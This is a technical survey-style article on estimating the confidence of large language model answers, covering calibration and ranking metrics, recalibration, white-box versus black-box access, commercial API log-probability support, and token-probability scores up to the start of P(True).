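# White-box and black-box confidence estimation for large language models

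## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

Confidence estimation for large language models assigns each answer a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. This is needed because a language model will answer nearly any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. With a usable score, a system can pass high-scoring answers straight to the user and send the rest to a person, a search tool or a stronger model. Researchers have built scores from the probabilities a model computes as it writes, its internal activations, its stated confidence, and the agreement among several answers to the same question. Methods that need only the returned text are called "black-box", while those that read numbers from inside the model are called "white-box".

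A confidence score, however it is produced, is useful only if it fits the pattern of right and wrong answers. It can fit in two different senses, and a score that is perfect in one sense can be worthless in the other.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and at each token position every layer computes a vector of activations, the hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

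$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$\pi_k$ is the probability of token $k$ as the next token, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lowering $T$ toward zero moves all the probability onto the top token, while raising it flattens the distribution toward equal probability for every token. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that a higher temperature raises the entropy (the spread) of any single distribution of this kind. They dispute the common belief that a higher temperature must also make whole generated texts more diverse.

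Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the token to the text and computes a new distribution from the longer text. Repeated sampling can therefore give different answers to the same question, which greedy decoding in principle never does.

The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

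$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Multiplying the probabilities of three tokens, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, gives about 0.68. This is the chance that sampling at $T = 1$ would produce this exact string, not the chance that the answer is right. If a true answer has several natural phrasings, its probability is split among them.

### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", to which a model might reply "Olympia" or "Corinth". Suppose it puts probability 0.7 on Olympia and 0.3 on Corinth. Uncertainty is a property of the question alone, $U(x)$, and the usual measure is the entropy of the possible answers:

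$$U(x) = -\sum_s p(s \mid x) \log p(s \mid x)$$

The entropy is 0.61 with natural logarithms, whichever answer the user receives. Confidence, $C(x, s)$, depends on both the question and the answer, so it could be 0.7 for Olympia and 0.3 for Corinth. Entropy can therefore flag the question as risky, but it can't help anyone choose between the two cities.

According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024), much of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as interchangeable, and only a smaller part separates them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) do separate them in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, and prefer the term "uncertainty" because most methods pool many responses instead of examining one. Many papers use a negated uncertainty score as the confidence score for the model's answer. This is defensible when each question contributes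 one answer to the test, since the score then only has to rank questions. Even so, Lin and colleagues found that confidence was a more reliable indicator than uncertainty of whether a particular response was correct.

Uncertainty is usually divided into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data or a better model, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the question or the data. Lin and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a question from 2023, "When did the Philadelphia Eagles win their latest Super Bowl?" The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a perfectly informed model could still be uncertain which year to give. Measuring the two types separately is hard for language models. Huang and colleagues note that nobody outside the developer can check whether a given fact was in the training data,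 and that the choice of decoding method adds noise. They cite a count in which about 62% of uncertainty papers estimate only the total.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) divide the sources of uncertainty more finely in *Why Don't You Know?*. They rewrote the same underlying questions in three ways to get 539 matched triplets. The first version has a single right answer, so only missing knowledge can cause doubt. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking what the user meant. A sensible response to the first is to look the fact up or abstain, to the second is to give any one of the accepted answers, and to the third is to ask for clarification.

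A single score does not distinguish these cases, and it can mislead in opposite directions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ equally good answers gives each one $1/N$, so it may be fully informed about the Civil War and still assign only 0.5 to a correct reply. Ambiguous questions had the reverse effect. The models almost never asked for clarification but chose one reading and answered it, with high probability and good agreement across samples, and the confidence scores were higher than for ordinary wrong answers.

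### Calibration and discrimination

Take a set of $n$ graded answers. Answer $i$ has a confidence score $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (How to decide that an answer is correct is a problem in itself, and the decision affects every measure below.)

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

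$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1]$$

so that out of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 are right. With language models one has to specify what the prediction is. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, where the prediction is the next token of a text, from semantic calibration, where it is the answer to a question. The two need not go together, and it is the second that a user of a question-answering system cares about.

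Discrimination is a score's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) calls such a score a relative confidence score, and calls one that matches how often answers are actually correct an absolute confidence score.

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Since a finite test rarely contains many answers with exactly the same score, the analyst sorts answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy:

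$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

A lower ECE is better. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins, and an overconfident model's points fall below the diagonal. Geng and colleagues warn that the choice of bins matters because errors within one bin can cancel. For example, a model might score half its answers 0.6 and the other half 0.9, and get 90% of the first group right but only 60% of the second. The ECE is 0.3 if each group has its own bin, but zero if both share one wide bin, even though the answers with higher scores are right less often.

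For discrimination the usual choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The name comes from a plot, but the number has a direct reading: pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half. If there are $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong answers,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i:\, y_i = 1} \; \sum_{j:\, y_j = 0} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

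A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random scores achieve on average.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

For example, say a method scores six answers at 0.9, four of which are correct, and another four at 0.6, one of which is correct. Five of the ten answers are correct, so the baseline for comparison is a rule that assigns 0.5 to every answer regardless of the question.

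| Measure | Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 | Constant score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.28 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70 | 12.5 / 25 = 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | (0.04 + 1.62 + 0.16 + 1.08) / 10 = 0.29 | 0.25 |

In the ECE row, the two gaps are the differences between each group's score and its accuracy, which is 0.667 for the 0.9 group and 0.25 for the 0.6 group. The AUROC row uses 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, and the scores are tied in 11.

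The constant score is useless because it can't separate good answers from bad ones, yet it does better on two of the three measures. It does well on ECE because anyone who knows the overall accuracy can give every answer that value as its score and be perfectly calibrated, so a low ECE alone is easy to achieve.

The Brier result is less obvious, because the Brier score does give credit for discrimination. Write $a$ for the overall accuracy, and for each group $g$ of answers with the same score write $w_g$ for its share of the answers, $a_g$ for its accuracy and $c_g$ for its score. Then

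$$\mathrm{Brier} = a(1-a) \;-\; \sum_g w_g (a_g - a)^2 \;+\; \sum_g w_g (c_g - a_g)^2$$

The first term is 0.25, the same as the constant's score. The method's separation of good answers from bad subtracts 0.042, and its overconfidence adds 0.082, for a total of 0.29. The total is worse than the constant's because the miscalibration outweighs the information in the confidence scores.

The first term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. If a model is right 90% of the time, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.09. This is much better than 0.29, even though a constant confidence can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

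### Answering only when confident

Many applications need a cut-off more than they need a probability: answer if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, otherwise abstain. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) has the general formula; for right-or-wrong grading it becomes

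$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i (1 - y_i)\, \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq \tau]}$$

In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives coverage of 60% and a risk of one third. Lowering it to 0.6 gives full coverage and a risk of one half. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better. Some papers instead report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which equals one minus the AURC with this grading.

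Confident errors raise the AURC the most, because a wrong answer near the top of the ranking stays in the accepted set at almost every threshold. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula in which an error that outranks a fraction $G$ of all answers has weight $-\ln(1-G)$. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of about 0.7, and one that outranks 99% of the answers has a weight of 4.6.

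Tied scores complicate this calculation. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes a widely known implementation that accepts answers one at a time even when their scores are equal, so the order of the data file affects the result. On the ten answers above, that procedure returns 0.21 if the correct answers come first within each tied group and 0.59 if the wrong ones do. For the constant score, the result can range from 0.18 to 0.82. Averaging over random orders gives 0.38 for the method and 0.50 for the constant score. This problem is very common with scores that take only a few values, such as round percentages.

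*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. When the curves cross, the AUROC and AURC can rank the models differently. The AURC depends heavily on accuracy, because a model with few errors has low risk at any coverage. A common correction, the excess AURC, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several demonstrations that accuracy still influences the result.

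The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) goes further and rescales. It starts from a curve of the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, define it as

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

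where the oracle rejects the worst answers first. Random rejection gets 0, the oracle gets 1, and a score that ranks worse than chance goes negative. Unlike the AUROC, the PRR works with graded quality, so nobody has to pick a cut-off between "right" and "wrong" for a half-correct answer. Vashurin and colleagues complain that earlier papers picked that cut-off rather arbitrarily.

But the PRR has its own arbitrary setting, the maximum share of answers rejected. Goloburda and colleagues set this limit at 75%, while *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent should defer to a larger model, sets it at 50%. On the ten answers, the PRR is 0.37 with no limit and 0.43 with a 50% limit, so PRRs from papers with different limits are not comparable.

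Goloburda and colleagues used the PRR to measure how mixed sources of uncertainty affect confidence estimation. They tested 16 methods and averaged the results over five models. The PRRs ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 on questions with a single right answer, and from 0.31 to 0.43 on a mixture of all three question types. Every method scored lower on the mixture. Part of the drop comes from a grading decision. Only a request for clarification counted as a correct response to an ambiguous question, so nearly every confident reply to one was an error by definition. That decision seems fair, but the same methods will score higher on a benchmark without ambiguous questions. The test did not include reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

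### Recalibration

Overconfidence of the kind in the example is often easy to repair. Given a set of labelled answers that played no part in training, one fits a function from raw scores to probabilities and applies it to new answers. Logistic mapping, also known as Platt scaling, has two parameters:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha c + b)}}$$

The input can be a logit or any other raw score, and the fit minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed outcomes. For the ten answers the solution is $\alpha = 5.97$ and $b = -4.68$, which sends 0.9 to 0.667 and 0.6 to 0.25, the actual accuracies of the two groups. The ECE drops from 0.28 to 0, and the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.21, now ahead of the constant. (These figures flatter the method, because the fit and the test use the same ten answers. On new data some error would remain.)

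The AUROC stays at 0.70 because it depends only on which of two scores is higher. A strictly increasing function preserves every such comparison, including ties, so the ranking, the AURC and the PRR also stay the same. Poor calibration alone is therefore no reason to discard a score if labelled data are available to recalibrate it, but this kind of recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking.

Some popular mappings are not strictly increasing. A logistic mapping increases only if $\alpha$ is positive. Binning replaces each score with the average accuracy of its bin, which can reverse the order of two bins, and Vashurin and colleagues note that this can change the quality of the ranking unpredictably. Standard isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, so it can map different scores to the same value. Vashurin and colleagues use a variant that joins the points with sloping lines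 to preserve the order.

Temperature scaling reuses the softmax temperature $T$, but fits it to labelled data instead of setting it for text generation. Guo and colleagues popularized the method with image classifiers, where a single fitted temperature cut the ECE of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Scaling never changes which option ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. It works equally well from the full list of probabilities or from logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that the fit has a unique best temperature as long as the labelled set contains at least one error. If there are no errors, the best temperature is zero, which means total confidence in every prediction, and they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a guard against small samples.

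Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within one question, but it can change the order of confidence scores across questions. Suppose one multiple-choice question has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. The first question has the higher top score. At a temperature of 0.5, the top scores become 0.52 and 0.69, so the second question now has the higher one. This can't happen with only two options, such as "True" and "False", because the top probability increases with the gap between the two logits, and temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number. With more options, temperature scaling can raise or lower the AUROC.

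All of these repairs also assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones. A mapping fitted to trivia may be badly off for arithmetic.

### The question sets

Most evidence about confidence scores comes from question answering, mainly because reference answers make grading cheap. The sets differ a good deal in what they ask for. In the versions that Vashurin and colleagues used, reference answers average about four tokens in TriviaQA and CoQA and about 129 in GSM8K, a large difference for any score that multiplies token probabilities. Seven sets recur in the literature:

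- **TriviaQA** consists of trivia questions with short factual answers, which researchers often pose without any supporting text.
- **HotpotQA** asks questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- **CoQA** presents a passage and a conversation about it, in which later questions depend on earlier ones.
- **SQuAD** asks about a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer word for word; a 2018 extension added some 50,000 questions that a model should decline to answer.
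- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- **TruthfulQA** collects questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception.
- **GSM8K** contains grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve.

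## What each level of access makes visible

Anyone who wants a confidence score for an answer first has to know what the model's interface returns. Most users send text to a company's server, and the company decides what to send back.

With **text-only access**, the user sees only the reply, such as "Olympia" for the question about Zeus's city. The user can ask again, rephrase the question or ask how sure the model is, but this only produces more text.

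**Probability access** also shows the probability of each token in the reply and of a few of the most likely alternatives, usually as natural logarithms. If each city is a single token, the user sees −0.36 for Olympia and −1.20 for Corinth, the logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. A user with text access alone would have to ask the same question many times to estimate these probabilities.

**Full access** means having the model's weights on a machine the user controls. The user can read the hidden state at every layer and token position, get the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and change the weights by further training. They can also run the model over text it did not write, such as "Athens", to find the probability it would have given that text.

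Each level of access includes everything available at the levels below it. Methods that need only text therefore tend to work on open models too, as Xie, Liu and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024), but many methods for open models cannot be used on closed ones.

### Competing names for the levels

Researchers have not settled on names for these levels. Geng and colleagues define white-box methods as those that assume access to the model's state at every position, and black-box methods as those that use only the generated text. Taken literally, their definition of "white-box" requires full access, but they also include methods that need only token probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026)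 divide the two categories in the same way.

Xie and colleagues reserve "white-box" for models with accessible parameters and use "gray-box" for models with visible logits. Confusingly, they also use "gray-box" for a text-only model that the user pairs with a second, open model. In that case, the probabilities come from the second model, which might have answered differently from the model that wrote the answer.

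The taxonomy of Geng and colleagues also divides each side by source of information. The white-box sources are logits, internal states and semantics. The black-box sources are agreement among answers, stated confidence, and surrogate models (the stand-ins just mentioned). They draw the sources as overlapping circles, with semantic entropy where logits and semantics overlap. They place P(True) where all three white-box sources overlap, because the probability of "True" also reflects internal states and meaning. This is equally true of every token probability, since the model computes all its logits from hidden states. Semantics also fits poorly in a scheme about access, because anyone with two answers can compare their meanings.

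### Sorting by the least access needed

A simpler test is to find the least access a user needs to compute the score. The table applies this test to the main families.

| Family | Least access | Calls to the model | Labelled answers needed | Naturally between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability | 1 (the answer itself) | No | Yes for a probability, no for a log probability or an entropy |
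| P(True) | Probability | 2 (the answer, then a verdict) | No | Yes |
| Probe on hidden states | Full | 1 (the answer itself) | Usually | Yes, for most classifiers |
| Stated confidence | Text-only | 1, or 2 if the user asks afterwards | No for numbers, sometimes for phrases | Yes for numbers |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | Text-only | 1 per sampled answer | No | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Text-only, or probability for the weighted form | 1 per sampled answer | No | No |

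The test is what access is needed to compute the score, even if a method trains the model first. Ou and colleagues, for example, list SaySelf as white-box. SaySelf fine-tunes a model on confidence estimates derived from disagreements among the model's own sampled reasoning chains, then uses reinforcement learning to penalise overconfidence on wrong answers. Both steps require access to the weights, but the trained model writes its confidence as ordinary text, so someone who sees only its replies can read the score. Using a probe, by contrast, requires access to the hidden states every time.

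The number of calls is only a rough measure of how much computation a method needs, because a P(True) verdict can be one token long, while every extra sample is a whole answer. Comparing the samples also takes computation. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a method that checks whether each answer in a pair implies the other needs 90 comparisons. A small separate model can do these on the user's own machine, without further access to the model under test. Ou and colleagues rate the computation needed as low for P(True), medium for semantic entropy, and high for P(IK), a probe that predicts whether the model knows the answer. The high rating for P(IK) presumably reflects training, since a trained probe adds very little computation to each answer.

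The labelled-data column covers only the raw score. Researchers must convert phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" into numbers, either by hand or, as Wang and Zhang describe, by learning the conversion from a small labelled set. Recalibration requires labelled answers for every family of methods. The two-parameter logistic mapping described earlier needs only scores and outcomes, which a user with text-only access can collect. Xie and colleagues therefore seem too strict when they call logistic calibration unsuitable for black-box models on the grounds that it requires internal access or fine-tuning.

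As for the last column, Wang and Zhang mark all the stated-confidence methods they list as giving a number from 0 to 1 directly, though such a number need not be calibrated. They do not mark semantic entropy this way, which with ten equally weighted samples ranges from 0 to 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten.

### When text can replace probabilities

The boundary between text-only and probability access is less firm than the table suggests, because a user can estimate some probabilities by sampling. P(True) is the clearest case. With probability access, the user asks once whether the answer is true and reads off the probability of "True". Without it, the user can ask the same thing $N$ times and count the replies. If the true value is $p$, the standard error of the count is

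$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{25}} = 0.08$$

for $p = 0.8$ and 25 replies. Halving the error takes 100 replies.

An error of 0.08 may be tolerable in a probability, but it damages a ranking. If two answers have true values of 0.8 and 0.9, sampling 25 replies for each puts them in the wrong order about one time in six, if ties count as half. Near the top of the scale, the problem is ties. Log probabilities would easily separate values of 0.99 and 0.999, but about three times in four, all 25 replies for both answers are "True" and both answers score 1.

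The count also estimates the model's probability of "True" only at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94, and at zero the model always replies "True". A user who can't see or set the temperature doesn't know whether the count estimates the right probability.

A model that reasons before its verdict raises a different difficulty. Write $r$ for the chain of thought. The probability of "True" at the end of one reply is conditional on the chain that came before it, while the count over many replies estimates an average over chains:

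$$P(\text{True} \mid x, s) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, s)\, P(\text{True} \mid x, s, r)$$

If a chain of reasoning has just concluded that the answer is right, the model's probability for "True" will be close to 1, even if half of the other possible chains would have concluded the opposite. The text-only estimate may be better here, because a probability read after a single chain misses the variation between chains.

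Some interfaces reveal probabilities indirectly. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a parameter that adds a chosen amount to a token's logit before sampling. At temperature zero, a user can raise the logit of "False" until the model outputs it instead of "True". The amount needed equals the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1.39 means odds of four to one in favor of "True", or a probability of 0.8 if no other token is plausible. Ten requests, each halving a range from 0 to 10, measure the gap to within about 0.01, which is far more precise than an estimate from 25 samples. In principle, a user with text-only access can therefore recover probabilities for a two-way question, but only on models that accept both settings.

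Semantic entropy has a white-box form and a black-box form. Both group sampled answers by meaning and measure how the answers spread across the groups, but one weights each group by its answers' probabilities and the other by its number of samples. Ou and colleagues describe the probability-weighted form and call the method white-box. Wang and Zhang include semantic entropy in their black-box benchmark, where only the count-based form is possible.

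A model's stated confidence is normally just text, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the number as one draw from a distribution over possible numbers. A user with access to token probabilities can read that distribution from the digits. Suppose a model puts 0.6 on "90", 0.3 on "70" and 0.1 on "50". Greedy decoding returns 90%, while the probability-weighted average is 80%. This is straightforward only if each number is a single token. If the model writes "8" and then "5", the first-digit probabilities show how likely the eighties were relative to the seventies, but the second-digit probabilities cover only the eighties.

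How much this average adds depends on how widely the model's confidence values vary for a given question. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to state its confidence more accurately, it used few distinct values for any one question, and the entropy of its confidence tokens stayed low throughout. The average will then usually be close to the number the model writes.

Hidden states can't be estimated from text in this way. Counting sampled replies works for P(True) because each reply is a random draw from that probability, but no reply is a draw from a hidden state. Token probabilities aren't a substitute either, because they depend directly on only the last layer, and Geng and colleagues report that some of the best signals for telling right answers from wrong ones come from certain middle layers. A user without the weights can run the same text through an open model,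 but will get that model's hidden states, not the original's.

### What commercial interfaces return

As of late 2026, OpenAI's and Google's interfaces return token probabilities under some conditions. Xie and colleagues class GPT, Claude and Gemini together as black-box models, which is too coarse for at least GPT and Gemini.

According to OpenAI's reference page, users can get the log probability of each output token and of up to 20 alternatives at each position. These log probabilities cover only the visible message, so users get none for the hidden reasoning. They also can't find the probability of a different answer that they supply, as they could with full access.

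Reasoning models mostly do not return token probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove the log-probability parameters whenever the reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two return no token probabilities. Databricks, which also serves OpenAI's models, lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as reasoning-only, so the same rule would exclude it. The rule has not always held in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, but also reports getting some from GPT-5.1.

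The level of access can depend on a setting. GPT-6.1 Terra offers probability access with reasoning off and text-only access with reasoning on. Switching reasoning off to see the probabilities also changes how the model answers, so the probability of the new answer is a poor measure of confidence in the old one. P(True) partly avoids this problem, because a user can get an answer from Terra with reasoning on, then submit that answer to the same model with reasoning off and read the probability of "True". However, the model may not be able to judge the answer reliably without reasoning.

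OpenAI's restrictions also affect text-only methods. The rule that removes log probabilities removes the temperature setting too, so a user who samples repeatedly can't choose how random the answers are. Newer models also reject the parameter that requests several answers at once, so the user has to send the question again for each sample.

Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. The announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), claims that the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box", using the term much more loosely than any of the surveys do. The interface returns the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer can request between 1 and 20 candidates per step, according to LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models. The probabilities help a developer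 see where the model was uncertain, but they do not expose the computation that produced them. Google Cloud recommends them for judging the model's confidence and warns that a low log probability can indicate a false statement.

Access to log-probabilities depends on the interface as well as the model. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer who moved to Google's newer Interactions interface complains that its settings lack the log-probability fields of the older one. In an earlier thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash hit a daily limit after three requests. Anyone who plans to rely on log-probabilities should test the exact model and interface first.

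OpenAI's guide gives no reason for its rule, but several are plausible. Token probabilities make a model easier to imitate, because a list of 20 alternatives with their probabilities at each position is much richer training data for a copy than the chosen token alone. With enough of these probabilities, an outsider can also work out some properties of the model's last layer. For reasoning models, log probabilities for the chain of thought would come attached to its tokens, and so would reveal text that the provider keeps hidden.

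## Confidence from token probabilities

Turning the token probabilities of an answer into one confidence score takes two choices: which tokens to count, and how to combine them.

### Combining the tokens of an answer

Take a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product, the sequence probability, is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $N$-th root for an answer of $N$ tokens:

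$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

This length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.71. The arithmetic mean, 0.73, is a common alternative that is less sensitive to a single improbable token. The minimum token probability, 0.5, depends only on the least likely token.

Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens the model didn't write:

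$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} \pi_{i,k} \log \pi_{i,k}$$

Here $\pi_{i,k}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $k$ at position $i$, and higher entropy means less confidence. Suppose that at the second position of the example, the model gave the remaining 0.5 to one other token. The entropy at that position would be 0.69. If the model had spread the 0.5 evenly over fifty tokens, the entropy would be 2.65, although the chosen token would have the same probability. Higher entropy doesn't always mean an error is more likely, because the one other token may state a different fact, while the fifty tokens may be different ways to word the same claim. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so a user who sees only 20 alternatives per position can only approximate it.

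### Likely wording and true answers

All of these scores measure how likely the wording was, so they can mislead when a right answer has several phrasings.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as answers to the same question. Suppose a model's answer begins with "George" with probability 0.6 and "Washington" with probability 0.3, and "George" is almost always followed by "Washington". The model then names the right man 90% of the time, but the two answers have sequence probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Length normalisation widens the gap, raising the two-token answer "George Washington" to 0.77 and leaving the one-token answer "Washington" at 0.3.

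Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to write a letter. Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on these questions, even those from TruthfulQA. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. The probabilities worked well for comparing concrete options, which is easier than judging whether any one of them is true.

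A second problem is that multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a four-token answer scores 0.81 and a 129-token answer about 0.001. Harder programming problems need longer solutions, so the product can look like a good confidence score because it partly measures length. To avoid this, Kadavath and colleagues averaged log probabilities over tokens instead of summing them.

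Averaging has the opposite weakness, because uninformative tokens dilute the signal. The table shows the effect of surrounding the three-token answer with seven filler tokens, each with probability 0.99.

| Score | Three tokens | With seven filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 |

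Predictable filler doesn't change the minimum token probability, but in a long answer the least likely token may be a harmless choice of words. Leaving filler out of the calculation is often simpler. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), average token log probability reached an AUROC of 0.80 only when the average was limited to answer-field tokens. The score still depends on the prompt, since every token probability is conditional on the text before it.

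### Weighting the tokens that carry the answer

If it isn't clear in advance which tokens matter, a method can weight them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, write the general form as

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,w_i}$$

Weights of 1 give the sequence probability, and weights of $1/N$ give the geometric mean.

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) introduced a method known as SAR, which bases the weights on meaning. A small sentence-comparison model measures how much deleting a token changes the meaning of the answer. SAR rescales these relevance values to sum to one, and its token-level score is

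$$\mathrm{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{R}_i \log p_i$$

where $\tilde{R}_i$ is the relevance of token $i$. Suppose the second token in the example has a relevance of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. TokenSAR is then 0.59, equivalent to a weighted geometric mean of 0.56, compared with 0.71 for equal weights. The full method also weights whole answers across several samples.

A relevant token can still have a low probability for a reason unrelated to facts, such as having many synonyms. Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to separate the two. At each position it takes the model's most likely alternatives and puts each into the claim in place of the original token. A language-inference model then decides whether the new version means the same as the original, contradicts it, or is about something else. The score for the position is

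$$\mathrm{CCP}_i = \frac{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{same}} \pi_{i,k}}{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{same or contradicting}} \pi_{i,k}}$$

and the product over positions is the score for the claim. Suppose the model has written "Zeus was the patron god of" and gives 0.42 to "Olympia", 0.18 to "Corinth" and 0.40 to words such as "the", which would start a different kind of claim ("the sky"). The plain token probability of "Olympia" is 0.42, but its claim-conditioned probability is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. The weak point is the sorting of alternatives. "The" might have led to "the city of Corinth", and a single token doesn't reveal this.

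Changing the softmax temperature takes less computation but helps less. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) recomputed sequence likelihood at temperatures of 0.5, 2 and 5 for 13 combinations of model and dataset. Compared with a temperature of 1, AUROC improved in none of the combinations at 0.5, in five at 2, and in four at 5.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues took a different route around the wording problem and had the model grade its own answer with a single token. Their method, P(True), has four steps:

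1. Ask the question and sample an answer.
2. Write a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False".
3. Read the probabilities of the two options as the next token.
4. Divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two.

$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

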